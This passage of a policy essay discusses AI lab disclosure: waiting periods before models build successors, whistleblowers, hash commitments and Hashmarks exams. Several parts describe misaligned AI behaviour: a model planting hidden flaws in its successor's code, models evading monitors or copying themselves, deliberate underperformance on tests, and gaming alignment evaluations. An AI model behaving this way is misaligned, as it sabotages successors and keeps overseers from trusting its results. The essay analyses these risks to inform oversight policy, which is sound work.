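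The rules would have had very different effects on Mythos Preview. The dates below are based on a waiting period that starts on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's staff received the model, and on Patel's treatment of Fable as the public version of Mythos.

| Rule | Earliest date for using the model to build its successor |
|---|---|
| No rule | 24 February |
| Anthropic's voluntary 14 days | 10 March |
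| Amodei's 60 to 90 days | 25 April to 25 May |
| Brinton's rule | 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 |
| Patel's rule | 7 September, or later if the 19 days offline don't count |

Anthropic would probably have released a public version sooner if its research had depended on that release, which is partly what Patel and Brinton want. The danger is that a company would rush its safety work to release a model earlier.

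Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how much such waits would slow AI progress. A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied from January 2027, would delay AI that can do all AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. With a 14-day wait, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks. In the same model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of a pre-training run caused a delay of only two or three days, because the company's other research continued. Lifland calls the figures highly uncertain and would prefer a longer wait.

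His estimate assumes that the wait applies to every improvement, however small. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". If the law set that threshold at 5 AECI points, a company could start using a model 4 points better at once, then do the same with the next one. To prevent this, a regulator would have to measure each model against the last one that had completed its wait.

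### Is a model that is unsafe for the public unsafe for research?

Patel argues that a company that doesn't trust a model with the public has even less reason to trust it to build the next model. He compares such a company to someone who thinks a dog is too dangerous for the park but leaves it at home with a baby. He says a company must solve all the problems involved in releasing a model, and others too, before it lets the model build its successor. If the company's monitors can't catch a model helping somebody make a biological weapon, he argues, the company can't trust them to catch a group of AI agents corrupting the next model's training data.

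The argument conflates the danger that strangers will misuse an obedient model with the danger that the model itself will misbehave. Suppose a company's filters miss one in 10,000 requests for help with a weapon. If strangers make a million attempts, about 100 will succeed, which could be far too many. But if a thousand vetted employees never ask for such help, the same filters are good enough inside the company.

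Suppose that a different model refuses every dangerous request but deliberately puts a hidden flaw in one of every 10,000 pieces of code it writes. It might look safe to release, but if it writes a million pieces of code for its successor, it will insert about 100 flaws, and it may put them where they would do the most harm. So a model can be unsafe for the public and fairly safe for research, or the reverse, and Patel is wrong that the problems of release are a subset of those of research.

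| Reason for withholding a model | Is it also a reason against using the model in research? |
|---|---|
| Strangers could use it for cyberattacks or weapons | Only if employees might misuse it or thieves might steal it |
| It deceives people, evades monitors or acts without permission | Yes, and the harm could pass to later models |
| The product isn't finished | No |

His conclusion still holds when a company fears the model's own behaviour. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that a misaligned model (one with goals its developer didn't intend) might secretly run copies of itself inside the company or corrupt its successor. It adds that tests of the finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Gioino reported that internal safeguards were missing, which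 would make such behaviour harder to stop. The employees in Mills's report were worried about the models rather than the customers.

A company has some advantages over the public in handling a model that might misbehave, because it can record everything the model does, restrict its permissions and shut it down quickly. But those measures help only if the company uses them and they work, and testers at Anthropic and OpenAI found gaps.

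Companies could disclose why they are withholding each model. If the reason is the risk of misuse, evaluators should look at the company's security and its control over staff access. If the reason is the model's own behaviour, the company should have to explain why using it even for research is acceptable.

### Subpoenas and whistleblowers

The journalist Kelsey Piper has called on Congress to subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz agrees, and thinks Congress should see METR's full report on the company's pace and whatever else Anthropic and Amodei know. The FTC's subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI concern safety incidents (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*), but a congressional committee could ask a wider question, such as how close Anthropic is to AI that improves itself.

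Congress could subpoena material that Anthropic had removed from a voluntary report, but it would get only what the company had already written down, and only once. Subpoenaing Anthropic alone would also punish the company that gave METR the most access, and its competitors might decide to refuse all outside access. A committee could avoid this by sending the same demand to every leading developer. It could read the answers in private and publish a few figures, such as how far each company's best internal model was ahead of its best public one.

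Employees can tell Congress about documents it wouldn't otherwise know to ask for. METR recommends much stronger protection for whistleblowers, because outsiders otherwise have little way of knowing whether a company follows its published policies. If the law had protected Mills's anonymous sources, they might have taken test records to a regulator.

Protection can also discourage concealment in advance. Suppose 20 employees know that a company has hidden a failed safety test, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is

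1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%

If better protection raises each employee's chance of disclosing to 5%, the chance that at least one does rises to 64%. In the earlier example, where exposure reduced trust twice as much as an admission, silence stopped being worthwhile once the chance of exposure reached 50%. Real employees don't decide independently, because punishing one can frighten the others, which is another reason to protect them.

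A law protecting whistleblowers would have to cover people who turn out to be wrong, as long as they acted in good faith. It would also have to give them a secure way to report confidential information. Otherwise an employee with evidence that a model has a dangerous hacking ability would have to either stay silent or go to the press.

### Hashes and Hashmarks

Some disclosures can wait if the company can later prove that it hasn't altered the record. For example, a company could test a model on 1 March, publish a hash (a short fingerprint) of the written record that day, and publish the record itself in June, when readers could check that it matches the hash. Anthropic promised to do much the same for its unpublished software flaws.

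The company must add a long random number to the record before hashing it. If the record contained only a whole-number score from 0 to 100, an outsider could hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matched. With the random number, there are far too many possibilities to try. The company reveals the random number in June with the score.

A match proves that the company had that exact record by 1 March. It doesn't prove that the results were true or that the company hadn't left out worse ones. A dishonest company could write ten forecasts, publish ten hashes, and later reveal only the forecast that came true. A regulator could prevent this by requiring every company to number its hashes and reveal the records behind all of them by a fixed date. Until then, a hospital that needs to repair its computers can't learn that from a hash.

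Hashes can also hide the answers to a dangerous exam. If researchers published a test of knowledge about biological weapons in the usual way, with the correct answers, they would be publishing a guide to the subject. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposed a way round this:

1. Several experts write questions and hash the answers, mixing each question into the calculation so that nobody can use one table of precomputed hashes for the whole exam.
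2. An auditor sends the questions, without the answers, to the other experts, who hash their own answers in the same way.
3. The auditor keeps the questions on which enough experts gave matching answers, and publishes them with the hashes. The auditor never sees the answers.
4. A developer puts the questions to its model, hashes the replies and counts the matches.

The answers must be short and exact, such as the standard name of a chemical, because a single different letter produces a completely different hash. They must also be hard to guess. To slow down guessing, Bricman suggests a hash calculation that takes an ordinary processor core about a minute. Trying 100,000 chemical names would take one core 69 days, but a thousand cores could finish in 100 minutes. If an attacker had a fairly knowledgeable model that put the right answer among its 100 best guesses, a single core could find it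 in under two hours.

A low score doesn't prove that a model is safe. The model might be able to answer correctly but give wrong answers on purpose, and Bricman says his method can't detect this. A company could also test a weaker model than the one it named. An exam with one-word answers can't show whether a model can carry out a long cyberattack. For an unreleased model, an outsider still has to watch the company run the test.

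### One model under three schemes

Suppose a company learns from tests on day 1 that its new model, Sieve, can find serious flaws in every popular web browser. Here is who would know what, and when, under three of the proposals. The exact days are assumptions because the proposals don't specify all of them.

| Scheme | Day 1 | Day 30 | Day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential reporting, based on Kolt and colleagues | Officials know what Sieve can do and how the company trained it | Experts and participating rivals know what it can do and how the company limits it, but not how to build it | Legislators and the public know nothing unless officials have told them |
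| Public reporting without release, based on Kokotajlo | Everyone knows Sieve's scores | Outside researchers can test it, and everyone can read the safety case | Everyone can read the researchers' criticisms, but the method and weights are still secret |
| Release before research use, based on Patel | Only the company and its testers know | The company releases a filtered version, and anyone can try it | The public has had it for 60 days, and the company can't use it to build a successor until day 120 |

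Under confidential reporting, rivals hear about Sieve before most browser users do, which is a problem if the purpose is to protect those users. This option helps criminals least, because they, like most users, know nothing on day 90 unless somebody leaks the information. Public reporting gives the earliest general warning. Under Patel's rule, the public waits a month but then gets the best evidence, because people can test the model themselves. Criminals can test it too, and will look for ways past its filters.

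None of the three schemes gets the browsers repaired, so the company has to report each flaw privately to the browser's maker, starting on day 1. It could also publish a hash of its test record that day and reveal the record on day 90. Officials could then check that the results they received on day 1 matched the company's records at the time.

### Objections

According to PulseAugur's summary, METR acknowledges that a company that must report dangers may stop looking for them. If a company has to report Sieve's ability only after finding it, it can avoid the report by not testing. The remedy is to require the testing too, as Amodei's risk assessments would, and to let outsiders choose some of the tests. A company could still test badly, so evaluators would need to see how hard it had tried to find the ability.

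Reporting also costs small firms a larger share of their revenue. A reporting team that costs $3 million a year would take 0.6% of revenue at a company earning $500 million and 30% at one earning $10 million. Lawmakers can exempt smaller developers, as California largely does, but a small firm might make a dangerous model by adapting one that somebody else has published. Basing the duties on a model's capabilities would cover such a firm, but it might not be able to afford the tests that show whether the duties apply. Free tests from a government body would help.

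Companies can also train their models to score well on the measures they have to publish. Cotra says it is already hard to tell whether good results on alignment tests come from better models or from models that have learned to pass the tests. Evaluators could keep some tests secret and choose them after the company has finished training. They could also publish examples of what the model did, which are harder to game than a score.

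Alarm is a harder problem, because some of it may be justified. Announcing that "a model can break into every browser" would frighten many people who could do nothing about it. It would be more useful to tell them to update their browsers this week because a model has found flaws in older versions. Officials could reasonably hold that announcement for a few days until the update was ready. Holding it for months to avoid worrying people would mean deciding for the public that it was better off not knowing. Secrecy also wouldn't keep people calm, since most Americans are already worried about AI.

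Finally, governments may misuse what they learn. Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic's Models Are Offline* (2026) blamed the June export controls on a six-year-old political grudge. Whether or not that is right, a company that feared retaliation would share less. Techdirt also noted that Amazon, which reported the jailbreak, is one of Anthropic's biggest investors, so information can reach the government through a company's own partners. Amodei wants officials to have the power to block dangerous models, including internal ones, but only through a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports this power but doubts that any procedure can remove disputed judgements, because nobody can measure the risks well. He still prefers giving officials the power to letting companies weigh the risks to the public against their own benefits.

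Officials could also misuse the capability itself. An intelligence agency that learned on day 1 of the browser flaws Sieve had found might use them for spying and want them left unrepaired. The company could limit this by reporting the flaws to the browsers' makers on the same day it reports to the government.
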